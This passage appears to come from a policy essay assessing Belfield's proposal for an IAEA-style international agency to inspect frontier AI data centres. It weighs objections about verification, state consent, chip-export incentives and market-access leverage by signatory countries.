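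Belfield answers three objections to the comparison. The first is that states do not agree on the danger of AI. He replies that evaluations will supply the evidence. The incidents of 2026 partly support him, since they prompted the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, but Trump still calls the existential risk from AI a "hoax". The second objection is that software is intangible. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to train such models with far less computing power, or across many small sites. The third objection is that the IAEA itself has failed, which he disputes.

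The comparison has another weakness. A nuclear inspector can measure how much uranium is in a store, but an AI inspector who finds the right number of chips, all running a declared training job, still doesn't know whether the model can design a toxin. Finding that out requires testing the model with good elicitation, private questions and the developer's help. Belfield foresees inspectors running evaluations inside data centres, but says that doing this without leaking secrets will take more research and pilot projects.

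The weakest step in Belfield's proposal is getting states to consent. Belfield writes that participating states "could allow" the agency to monitor them and later to visit their data centres. But nearly all the data centres that matter are in the United States or China, or belong to American or Chinese companies. American officials reject anything resembling global governance, and Chatham House concludes that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential weights.

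Belfield would encourage countries to join by offering access to advanced chips. Under a separate treaty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries could import the chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This might persuade Norway or Kenya, but neither has a frontier developer to inspect. The United States, whose consent matters most, would have little reason to admit inspectors, because American companies design the best chips and Washington already decides who may buy them. China wants the chips and might accept inspections to get them, but only if Washington were willing to sell them to a rival.

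Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objects that a worldwide agreement will take years to negotiate while companies carry on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather governments enforced existing laws, including those against hacking, and threatened executives with prison.

The signatories could start without the host states by using access to their markets as leverage. If the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the others agreed to bar the sale of any frontier model until a shared body had tested it, a developer that refused testing would lose far more than it would by leaving only the British or Norwegian market. The signatories could pool their testers and accept one result, which would spare the developer a dozen separate tests. The US government might retaliate, and some signatories would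 probably give way. The agreement would also not affect a model sold only to American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.
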